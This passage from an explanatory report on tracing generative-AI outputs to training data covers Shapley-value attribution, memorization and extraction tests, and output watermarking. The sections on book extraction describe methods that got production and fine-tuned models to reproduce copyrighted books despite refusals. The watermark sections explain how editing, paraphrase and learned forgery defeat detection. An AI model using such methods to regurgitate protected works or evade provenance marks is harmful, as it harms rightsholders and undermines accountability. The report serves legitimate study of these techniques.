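One extension counts the AI developer as another contributor and gives any group without the developer a value of zero. If either of two identical works is enough to produce a value of 0.9, the developer gets 0.6 and the two owners get 0.15 each. The developer's share was also far larger than any owner's in the researchers' experiments. Adding one indispensable contributor can therefore sharply reduce everyone else's share.

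Computation limits the method to a few owners. Four owners form 16 groups, each of which needs its own model, and 30 owners form more than a billion. Sampling random orders reduces the number of models, and a developer can save more computation by fine-tuning a single model on one owner's works after another. A platform could also calculate shares for a sample of its outputs and apply the average to the rest. Even so, Wang, Deng and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners, because a small owner's share would be mostly insignificant and noisy. Lind would probably have to join a larger catalogue.

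### Shapley values from one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by measuring contributions within the actual training run. At each update, they calculate how much the loss on a chosen target text would have changed if only some of the batch had been used. They compute Shapley values for that update and add them up over the run, which the linearity axiom allows. The totals add up to the whole reduction in that loss during training.

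With a straight-line approximation, the values are the same as TracIn's scores, so they can also be far from the effects on the finished model.

A more accurate version adds a term for the curvature of the loss. This term lowers an example's value if the batch contains similar examples. It covers only examples in the same batch, so it does not directly adjust for copies used in different updates.

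The researchers trained the small version of GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, after removing its copyrighted parts. The simpler approximation took hardly any longer than ordinary training and was generally within 10 per cent of the true change in loss at a single update. The more accurate one took about twice as long and was generally within 4 per cent. About 16 per cent of the training texts had negative values, and a model retrained without them reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer updates. This is good evidence that the values help developers choose data.

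In another test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues had a language model write new texts on the same topics as existing training passages. On average, the original passage ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 by Shapley value and about 20,900th by the search formula BM25. They draw a stronger conclusion from this result, that authors deserve payment even when an output doesn't resemble their work. But a rank doesn't measure the size of a contribution, so a passage could rank 142nd and still account for a negligible part of the total.

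The method also requires the target text before training begins, and "Grey Ferry" didn't exist then. A developer could approximate the values later from saved checkpoints.

The original formula is for SGD. Ding and colleagues derived a version for Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, and GPT-2 trained at 95 per cent of normal speed with it. Its values correlated at above 0.99 with the measured effects of single updates, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula in the same test. The test covered only single updates, so it doesn't show how accurately the formula estimates an example's effect on the finished model.

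### The part of a score that belongs to one output

A recording can score highly for "Grey Ferry" simply because it scores highly for every song. Han, Liu and colleagues measured how common this is in music models. They fine-tuned MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes, on 30,000 ten-second segments. They then generated 480 pieces and scored every segment for every piece with six attribution methods and three variants. After putting the scores on a common scale, they split each one into three parts:

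score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is a segment's average score over all 480 pieces. To find the group part, the researchers sorted the pieces into 12 clusters with similar patterns of scores, then took the segment's average within a cluster and subtracted the global part. The specific part is the rest of the segment's score for a given piece. Suppose a segment of "Salt Road" scores 2.0 for "Grey Ferry", and averages 1.5 over the pieces in the "Grey Ferry" cluster and 1.2 over all pieces. The global part is 1.2, the group part 0.3 and the specific part 0.5.

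The global part made up between 1.4 and 65.1 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the model and the method. The group part made up between 2.8 and 23.9 per cent. Chance alone would give about 0.2 and 2 per cent. The table compares two methods on two of the models:

| Model | Method | Global | Group | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InspireMusic-1.5B | TracIn | 65.1% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
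| InspireMusic-1.5B | TRAK, strongest weighting | 2.2% | 4.1% | 93.7% |
| MusicGen-L | TracIn | 13.9% | 21.4% | 64.7% |
| MusicGen-L | TRAK, strongest weighting | 1.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

To check whether the parts correspond to real effects, Han, Liu and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores for one part, a tenth of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model again and compared it with a model that had lost 3,000 random segments. They tested plain gradient similarity and one version of TRAK. In every combination of model and method, removing the top global segments lowered the average log-likelihood of all the pieces. Removing the top segments for a cluster or a prompt caused an extra drop, on average, for the pieces it targeted. The effects were small, and even the largest extra drop for a prompt made each token only about 2.3 per cent less probable.

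A part's percentage of the variance is also a poor guide to its strength. For InspireMusic-1.5B, the global part made up only 3.6 per cent of the variance in TRAK's scores, but removing the top global segments lowered the log-likelihood of all pieces by 0.0188 per token. Removing the top segments for a prompt lowered the log-likelihood of that prompt's pieces by only 0.0118 per token more than that of other pieces in the same cluster.

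A "share of this output" could include both the global and the specific part, or only the specific part. A counterfactual measure should include segments with high global scores, because "Grey Ferry" would be less likely without them. But part of the royalty for almost every song would then go to those segments. Han, Liu and colleagues suggest that the global part is closer to a general payment for training. Counting only the specific part would reward what distinguishes "Grey Ferry" from similar songs, but pay nothing to musicians from whose recordings the model learned how a waltz goes.

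The specific part also depends on how someone groups the outputs. When the researchers grouped the pieces by genre instead of by score pattern, about half of the top 50 segments for each piece changed under the simpler gradient methods, and 20 to 36 per cent changed under the others. The score-pattern clusters matched neither genre nor basic features of the sound, so it would be hard to explain to a musician why one grouping was right.

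### Shares by agreement

One reply is that royalties have never required a causal measurement. Deng, Jiang and colleagues describe how Spotify pools its revenue and pays for each track in proportion to its share of all streams. Other services, such as Deezer, divide each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays. Neither rule measures how many people subscribed because of a particular song. The parties can still accept either rule as fair if they know it in advance and it applies to everyone.

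This is a good argument for letting people agree on shares, but it doesn't turn the shares into measurements. Unlike a stream, which a platform can count and an auditor can check, an attribution score is an estimate, and a different method may give other people the highest scores. The shares also depend on the payment rule. Deng, Jiang and colleagues simulated royalties for 500 generated songs, paying the 500 highest-scoring training pieces for each song. With the same scores, the best-paid 1 per cent of all training pieces received 2.6 per cent of the money when those 500 pieces shared it equally, and 10.8 per cent when payments depended on rank.

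An agreement can also change everyone's share without changing any effect. If the company with two of the three identical recordings persuades its rival to count recordings instead of owners, its share of the 0.9 rises from 0.45 to 0.6. Removing all of either owner's recordings would still not change how likely the phrase is.

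## Memorization metrics and matching against the training data

Outsiders can rarely check an attribution score, but anyone who has a book can see whether a model has reproduced a page of it. Some researchers therefore measure how readily a model reproduces a known work, while others search the training data for the same words as an output. A long match is better evidence that a model trained on a text than any attribution score is. But it applies only to the part of the output that matches, and it doesn't measure how much any one copy of the text contributed.

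### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a piece of training data when its parameters store that piece in recoverable form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the data exactly or almost exactly. A successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed one is only weak evidence against it, because a different prompt might have worked.

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who write on copyright and machine learning, argue that memorized text a model outputs must be in its parameters, because a model is not a "magical portal". *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which studies models whose parameters anyone can download, relies on the same reasoning. That reasoning holds only if the text wasn't in the prompt and was too long and distinctive for the model to produce from general patterns in the language.

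ChatGPT will repeat almost any sentence on request, including one written that morning, so repeating a passage on request doesn't show that a model memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate.

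One method counts a passage as memorized if someone can find a prompt, shorter than the passage, that makes the model produce it. Such a prompt exists for Llama 2 13B and the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known remark about the shots you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark that a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, although the model may well have done so.

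### The probability of a continuation

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test of memorization. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 English words) of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and count a success if it generates the other 50 exactly. The test usually uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a yes or no.

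Most services draw tokens at random, so a probability is more informative than a yes or no. The probability p of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.97, p is 0.97⁵⁰, or 0.22. Two tries give a 39 per cent chance of seeing the passage and three give 52 per cent. At 0.90 per token, p drops to 0.005, and it takes about 135 tries to reach an even chance. Small differences per token become enormous over a passage:

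| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 580 |
| 0.38 | 10⁻²¹ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ |

Greedy decoding would reproduce the first two passages on the first try, because every token in them has a probability above 0.5 and is therefore the most probable one. It can also miss a passage that users would often get. Suppose 49 of a passage's 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.97, but the remaining one has 0.45 and a rival token has 0.50. Greedy decoding always picks the rival token, so it never reproduces the passage, but random sampling would produce it exactly about one time in ten.

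To calculate p, the software feeds the true passage to the model and reads off the probability of each token, without generating any text. This requires access to those probabilities, which researchers have for downloadable models. With the commercial models they studied, Ahmed and colleagues could only send prompts and compare the responses with the book.

An exact match also fails if the model changes a single comma. Near-verbatim metrics allow small changes, usually by limiting the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five such changes in 50 tokens. There are too many possible variants to calculate their total probability exactly, so they can calculate only a lower bound.

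### Models trained with and without the text

Counterfactual memorization measures something closer to the leave-one-out effect. For a training text x, it is

average log-likelihood of x in models trained with x − average log-likelihood of x in models trained without x

This is the leave-one-out effect on the text itself rather than on some other output. Researchers can estimate it for many texts at once by training models on random halves of the data, as they do for datamodels. Banaei and colleagues made this type of measurement in their coin-flip experiment and found a gain of 0.0221 per token after one insertion.

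A gain of that size adds up to 1.1 over 50 tokens, which makes the passage about three times as probable. If its probability was 10⁻⁴⁰ without the insertion, it is now 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The model has learned something from the text, but the passage is still far too improbable for anyone to extract.

Conversely, a model may perfectly reproduce the words of a famous song that appear on thousands of web pages, even though the counterfactual memorization due to any one page is close to zero. So extraction doesn't measure the counterfactual effect of one contributor's copy.

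### Ruling out predictable text

A good language model can often guess how a sentence ends. To find out how often, Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly:

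| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be lucky guesses. With 50, only one of the later passages matched, and the model had very probably trained on another copy of it.

The same comparison can set a threshold for p. Suppose there are N later passages, called controls. For a passage under test, Cooper and colleagues calculate

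p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the passage being tested, the p-value is 5/5,001, or 0.1 per cent. Flagging only passages with p-values at or below that level will wrongly flag about one in a thousand texts that the model never trained on, as long as the controls are comparable to the passages being tested. At this threshold, the share of training passages flagged exceeded the false-positive rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token continuations, but only 1.06 points for 10-token ones. The model reproduces fewer passages exactly in the longer test, but that test detects more memorization that guessing can't explain.

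Other researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence because models sometimes complete passages that weren't in their training data verbatim. Cooper and colleagues reply that the data probably contained near-copies of those passages. That is reasonable, but it means a match is evidence that the model trained on a text or something close to it, not necessarily on the rightsholder's exact document.

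### Coverage of whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 50 books on 17 downloadable models. Ahmed and colleagues report that it found Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books so heavily that the model could reproduce nearly the whole text from a short opening.

Cooper and colleagues later measured the same model's memorization of four books, using matched controls. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at each position and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. Coverage is the fraction of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the probability of the highest-scoring passage in a control book, which was by the same author and published after the model's training data ended.

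They first had to remove quotations from the control books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly encountered in training. Without this step, Poe's verses would have raised the bar for Collins's novel. The table gives coverage at the resulting thresholds, and at thresholds 100,000 times higher:

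| Book | Coverage at the matched threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | Effectively none | Effectively none |

The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so most of this text would never appear in practice. At a thousand tries per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to reach a 95 per cent chance of appearing. When Cooper and colleagues allowed 100,000 tries per passage, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* fell to 12.3 per cent for exact text and 18.7 per cent for near-verbatim text. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that have a probability above the matched threshold and would appear within a realistic number of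 tries.

The 68.5 per cent figure is evidence about what the parameters store, while the 12.3 per cent figure is closer to what a patient user could obtain. Even the lower figure applies only to a user who already has the preceding 50 tokens of the book.

The control is also only one book, and a single high-scoring passage sets the threshold. Unlike the Wikipedia test, this procedure has no known false-positive rate. A famous novel could be somewhat easier to predict than its author's new one because reviews, summaries and fan fiction discuss its plot and characters. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the result, since coverage falls only moderately when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

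Ahmed and colleagues studied four commercial models in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Instead of scoring separate passages, they had each model continue the text at length and compared the result with the book, counting only long, nearly exact passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run with each model recovered the following fractions:

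| Model | Fraction of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

This book is the strongest example of memorization, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered far less of most others. They tried 11 books in copyright and recovered 10 per cent or less in most experiments. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, they recovered at least 94 per cent of each of four books, two in copyright and two in the public domain. The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent may reflect that refusal more than how much of the book its parameters store.

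### The dispute over five-word matches

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report high coverage for many more books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For each passage of a few hundred words, they drew 100 responses to a prompt that contained a summary but no excerpt. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in a response. By this measure, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

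Cooper and colleagues believe that several papers, including this work, overstate extraction. They object to matches too short to distinguish memorization from predictability, prompts that leak the target text, and the lack of a matched comparison with books the models had not trained on. A five-word match is about seven tokens long, compared with 50 in the standard test.

Pooling makes short matches a bigger problem. A hundred responses to every passage are together about a hundred times as long as the book, and a matching run of words counts wherever it occurs in the book. A phrase like "at the end of the day" is almost certain to appear in that much text.

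The summaries in the prompt could also supply the words. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Ruth hid the letter inside the piano", and the summary reads "Ruth hides her father's letter in the old piano". Given this summary, a model that had never trained on the novel might well write the original sentence. Liu and colleagues remove matching runs of words that also appear in the prompt, but the summary and the sentence share no run of five words, so all seven words of the sentence could count as memorized.

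The current version of the paper includes several checks that bear on these objections. One divides coverage by the length of the matching runs. The table compares the original measure with the fraction of a book inside runs of at least 50 words, which is stricter than the 50-token norm. For the two averages, the last column is the product of the average coverage and the share of it that came from long runs:

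| Book and model | Covered by runs of 5 words or more | Covered by runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| Average, fine-tuned on a different author | 48.5% | About 2.7% |
| Average, fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2% | About 0.6% |

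The objection about length is therefore right for the typical book. Runs of five to nine words made up more than three quarters of the average coverage. DeepSeek-V3.1 covered 38.9 per cent of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* without producing a run of more than 20 words from the passage it was asked about. GPT-4o covered 60.8 per cent of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* with 117 such runs, the longest of them 225 words. Coverage is a poor guide to memorization because the two scores are fairly similar even though the results are so different.

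The objection fails for *Coraline* and the other books at the top of the table. Nobody writes 50 consecutive words of a particular novel by accident, and a summary half as long as the passage can't provide them.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much overlap occurs by chance. Two unrelated books cover an average of 0.9 per cent of each other. The average was 11.1 per cent when they compared a book with text that the fine-tuned models had generated for an unrelated book. Both figures are well below the main results. But neither comparison used a prompt containing a summary of the book being scored, so the figures measure common phrases and don't test for leakage.

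To test for leakage, the researchers checked whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all between −0.04 and +0.09. This is good evidence that the long matches didn't come from the summaries, but weaker evidence about the short ones, because the researchers correlated the overlap with each passage's longest match, not with the number of short matches. On average, the summaries contained 57 per cent of the proper nouns in the passage.

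Two other results support Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o without fine-tuning covered only 7.4 per cent of the books when given the same kind of summaries, so a summary alone doesn't produce high coverage. About 40 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different passage than the one in the prompt, so a summary is unlikely to have leaked them.

Their argument from agreement between models is less convincing. They found that coverage of individual books had a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two of the three models, and they attribute this to shared training data. But a book full of ordinary phrases would also score higher with all three.

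The most direct test would be to run the whole procedure on a book published after the models' training, using summaries of its own passages. The resulting coverage would estimate the error in the other figures. Until then, the number in the right-hand column is the safer one to quote. Low coverage is also weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a book. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. Coverage reached 92.0 per cent before this training and was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent after it, although the model had already learned the books.

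### Searching the training data

All these tests start from a book that someone suspects the model has memorized. For a new output, such as the words of "Grey Ferry", it may not be clear which work to check, so the search has to start from the output and look through the training data.

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It works in four steps:

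1. Find the longest runs of words in the response that appear exactly somewhere in the training data.
2. Keep the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, because they are long or contain rare words.
3. Retrieve training documents that contain these runs.
4. Rank the documents by how much their wording resembles the response as a whole.

The search takes seconds, even over trillions of tokens, because it uses an index called a suffix array. The array lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 4 trillion tokens takes at most 42 halvings.

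Exact search is fast, but it misses copies that differ in small details such as the shape of a quotation mark. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest runs that their models had reproduced from each book and searched for them in two collections of web text, of 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens. About 90 per cent of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in either collection. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, the share without a match fell to about 13 per cent.

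BM25, the search formula that earlier sections compared with influence functions, doesn't need the words to be in order. It adds up a score for every word that the query and a document share. For a document of average length, the usual formula is

score = Σ ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × 2.2f/(f + 1.2)

where N is the number of documents, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word appears in this document. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word that appears in 10 of them counts about 17 times as much as a word that appears in half of them. The fraction limits the effect of repetition, so that ten uses of a word count only about twice as much as one. BM25 misses a paraphrase that uses other words.

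Embedding search can find paraphrases. A separate neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the program looks for training texts whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the output's. The same method works for images and music. What counts as similar depends on the network's training. A network trained to detect copies will match a photograph of a lighthouse at sunset with a cropped or mirrored version of itself, while one trained on captions may match it with any picture of a lighthouse at sunset. In music, one network might place "Grey Ferry" next to other accordion recordings, and another next to other versions of the melody.

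Some systems have this kind of search built in. For example, Madsen and colleagues designed the language model Steerling-8B so that users can retrieve training data similar to any part of its output.

A similarity search always returns a closest match, even if the model learned nothing from it. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues use for text would help here too. If recordings released after training are as close to "Grey Ferry" as the top results from the training data, the similarity is not evidence that the model used those results.

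### What a long match establishes

Suppose 60 consecutive words of the 200-word lyrics to "Grey Ferry" match the lyrics Marta Lind wrote for "Salt Road". If the user didn't put those words in the prompt and no retrieved document contained them, the model almost certainly learned them from Lind's text or a copy of it. That conclusion doesn't require the developer's cooperation or any retraining, which is why extraction has become common evidence in copyright cases.

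The match doesn't show which copy the model learned from. It might have been on Lind's own website, in a lyrics database, on a fan's blog or in a pirated songbook. Liu and colleagues tried to identify the source for books. They found 80 of their 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis, and argue that the runs they didn't find in web text point to training on complete copies. They acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial. The two collections of web text they searched were for training OLMo models, and the makers of GPT-4o and Gemini don't publish their training data, so those models may have trained on web pages missing from both web collections. Books with more Goodreads ratings also tended to have higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70), which suggests that copies and quotations on the web contributed.

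Even if an investigator finds the right document, its owner may not have written the matching text. For example, if a model outputs a verse from an old hymn, OLMoTrace may return a recipe blog that quotes it.

Matching also misses everything an author contributes besides exact wording. If the model retold the story of "Salt Road" in new words, an exact search would find nothing. An embedding search might find the song, but would also find songs that resemble it by coincidence. None of these searches would find Idris Bell's electronic track, which changed the mood of "Grey Ferry" by linking "harbour" with minor keys.

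Of the 200 words in the lyrics, 60 match Lind's text, a share of 30 per cent. This share could serve as a payment rule, but it doesn't measure the effect of her text, which may also have shaped the other 140 words. Those 140 words match nothing in the training data, so a count of matches gives no credit for them to the other people whose texts the model needed to train on to write them.

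## Watermarks, hidden marks and signed records

A search for matching words fails once a model has paraphrased its source. Developers and rightsholders can instead mark material in advance and look for the mark later. A developer can add an output watermark to the text, sound or images its model generates, to check later whether a given item came from that model. A rightsholder can put a hidden mark in a work before publication, to check whether someone trained a model on it. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record to a file, so that other people can check where the file came from.

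### How a secret key marks text

A language model often has several suitable words to choose from and picks one at random. A watermark replaces some of this randomness with a secret key. In a simple scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one. The model is then slightly more likely to pick a favoured token. The lists change at every step, so readers notice no pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the favoured tokens in a text.

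Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and each list holds half of the vocabulary. Ordinary text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the detector finds 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

Text written without the key would score this high about one time in 90,000. This p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no watermark. It is not the probability that a human wrote the passage, which also depends on how common watermarked text is among the passages someone checks.

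Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text works by a knockout tournament instead of a list. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
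3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them at random. The same token can enter more than once.
4. In each pair, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, until one token is left.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, but software can calculate the result without drawing them all. To detect the watermark, software averages the scores of the tokens in the text. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the watermark, so the watermark need not make any word more common overall.

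The watermark is stronger when the model has more choice of words. In a single round, the winning score is 1 three times out of four if the two candidates are different tokens, but only half of the time if they are the same token. If two words each have a probability of 0.5, the candidates differ half of the time and the average score is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.03, the average is only 0.515, and the detector needs more than 70 times as many tokens for the same certainty. A model that recites Marta Lind's lyrics from memory has almost no choice of words, so the watermark is weakest in the lines that most clearly come from her.

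### The Gemini trial and present use

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark harms quality by sending a random fraction of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and an equal number to the normal version. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test with 3,000 questions, human raters who compared answers side by side had no significant preference. This is strong evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but the trial did not test how well it survives editing.

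Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini, and other developers have since adopted similar marks, partly to comply with European labelling rules. Claude uses a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI has its own system, which Abu-Fadel (2026) identifies as textGrain in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. For images and sound, SynthID embeds the signal in the pixels or the waveform. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

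If "Grey Ferry" carried such a mark, a detector could show which company's model probably generated it. The result would not identify Lind or any other musician in the training data. Watermarks can also carry longer messages, and *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tests ones with 16, 32 or 64 bits. Sixteen bits are enough to distinguish 65,536 accounts, but an account number would identify the person who requested the song. Anthropic states that its mark carries no information about users.

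The mark also doesn't show how much of a text the model wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the worry that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark because Claude had tidied or translated it. Anthropic replied that light proofreading may change too few words for a detector to notice, but confirmed that a translation would carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. If Lind wrote a verse in Swedish and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry a full watermark even though the story and images were hers.

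### Editing, paraphrase and forgery

Editing weakens a text watermark because the detector needs the original neighbouring words to rebuild each list. In a scheme that uses the last four tokens, a token still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces a random quarter of the words, and each word is one token, that is true of 0.75⁵ of the tokens, or 24 per cent. The table extends the 200-token example to other lengths, with 65 per cent of the tokens on the favoured list before editing:

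| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens before editing | z before editing | z after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 520 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 3,200 | 2,080 | 17.0 | 4.0 |

A watermark in a long report can remain detectable after changes that would hide it in a short letter. Rewriting only one section also damages the watermark less than spreading the same number of changes throughout the text.

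OpenAI's own tests found a similar weakness. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector caught about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages with a target of 1 per cent false positives, but only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words were changed. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories of about that length, 100 of them from the watermarked model. The detector would flag about 80 of these and 9 of the other 900. If the writers of the generated stories had changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 17 of them and the same 9 others, so about a third of the flagged writers would be innocent. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

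A full paraphrase does even more damage. Anthropic concedes that replacing every word removes its mark, but says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point about authorship, but it doesn't help someone trace where the ideas came from.

Other researchers have focused on the risk of false accusation. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score for SynthID-Text instead of the trained classifier DeepMind had proposed, because a classifier's error rate depends on the texts it was trained on. *Watermarking* (2026) argues that average benchmark accuracy guarantees nothing about the next document. It proposes comparing each document with sets of marked and unmarked examples, which gives two p-values. An auditor can then set separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a model and wrongly ruling the model out. These limits hold only if the examples resemble the document,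 including in how people have edited it.

Watermarks can also be forged, and better statistics can't solve this problem. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that one model can learn another's watermark by training on its outputs, and *DITTO* (2025) used this to make a different model's text appear to come from the watermarked one. A positive result therefore shows that a text carries a company's watermark, which usually, but not always, means that the company's model wrote it.

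### When a mark survives training

Watermarks can also help a rightsholder detect whether a model was trained on their text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call watermarked text radioactive because a model trained on it becomes slightly more likely to choose the tokens favoured by the watermark. They found that training on watermarked text left a clear trace, whereas training on unmarked text was hard to detect in realistic conditions.

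*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test. An investigator feeds the marked text to the suspect model, records the token it predicts as most likely at each position, and counts how many of these tokens are on the secret favoured list for that position. If each list holds half of the vocabulary and the model was never trained on the marked text, about half of the predicted tokens should be on the lists. Each distinct context is counted only once, because a model may also repeat a phrase it has just read in the prompt.

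Suppose the favoured tokens make up 52 per cent of the predictions. Over 10,000 contexts, that is 200 more than expected, with a standard deviation of 50, so z is 4 and the p-value is about 0.00003. Over the 200 words of a song lyric, the same percentage gives a z of only 0.6. The test therefore works much better for a large publisher than for one songwriter.

The published results come mostly from fine-tuning, where the marked text is a substantial part of the data. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the radioactivity work, reports p-values below 0.00001 when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Five per cent of the data in OLMo 2 1B's main training stage would be 200 billion tokens, far more than any author has written.

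Later training weakens the trace. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) fine-tuned a model on a watermarked set of instructions, then trained it further on 2.94 million unmarked samples. The p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, which corresponds to a fall in z-score from about 20.6 to 12.5. If both tests scored the same number of tokens, the signal lost about 40 per cent of its strength. The 2023 work on learnability found that models lost a learned watermark after fine-tuning on ordinary text, but it looked for the watermark in what the models wrote. A test that adds up small tilts over many predictions may detect traces too weak to find in a single response.

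Ratings can also pass on a watermark. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model received only numerical scores for its answers, with no examples to copy, yet it picked up a watermark that appeared in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. The watermark was still detectable after continued training, and deliberate removal reduced it further. Watermarking ratings is one of the few methods that could give evidence about people who supply judgments instead of texts, although the experiment used automated evaluators.

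Whether an image model picks up a watermark from its training images depends on the type of model. *BitMark* (2025) found strong radioactivity, meaning the watermark reappeared in the model's output, when researchers fine-tuned image generators that build a picture piece by piece. Some watermarks disappear when developers train latent diffusion models on marked images, possibly because these models compress the images and then add noise to them.

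Radioactivity could also help when one model trains on another's output. If the first company had watermarked its ten thousand synthetic waltzes, it might be able to show that the second company trained on them. It still couldn't show that the waltzes depended on Lind's recording.

### Keeping control versions private

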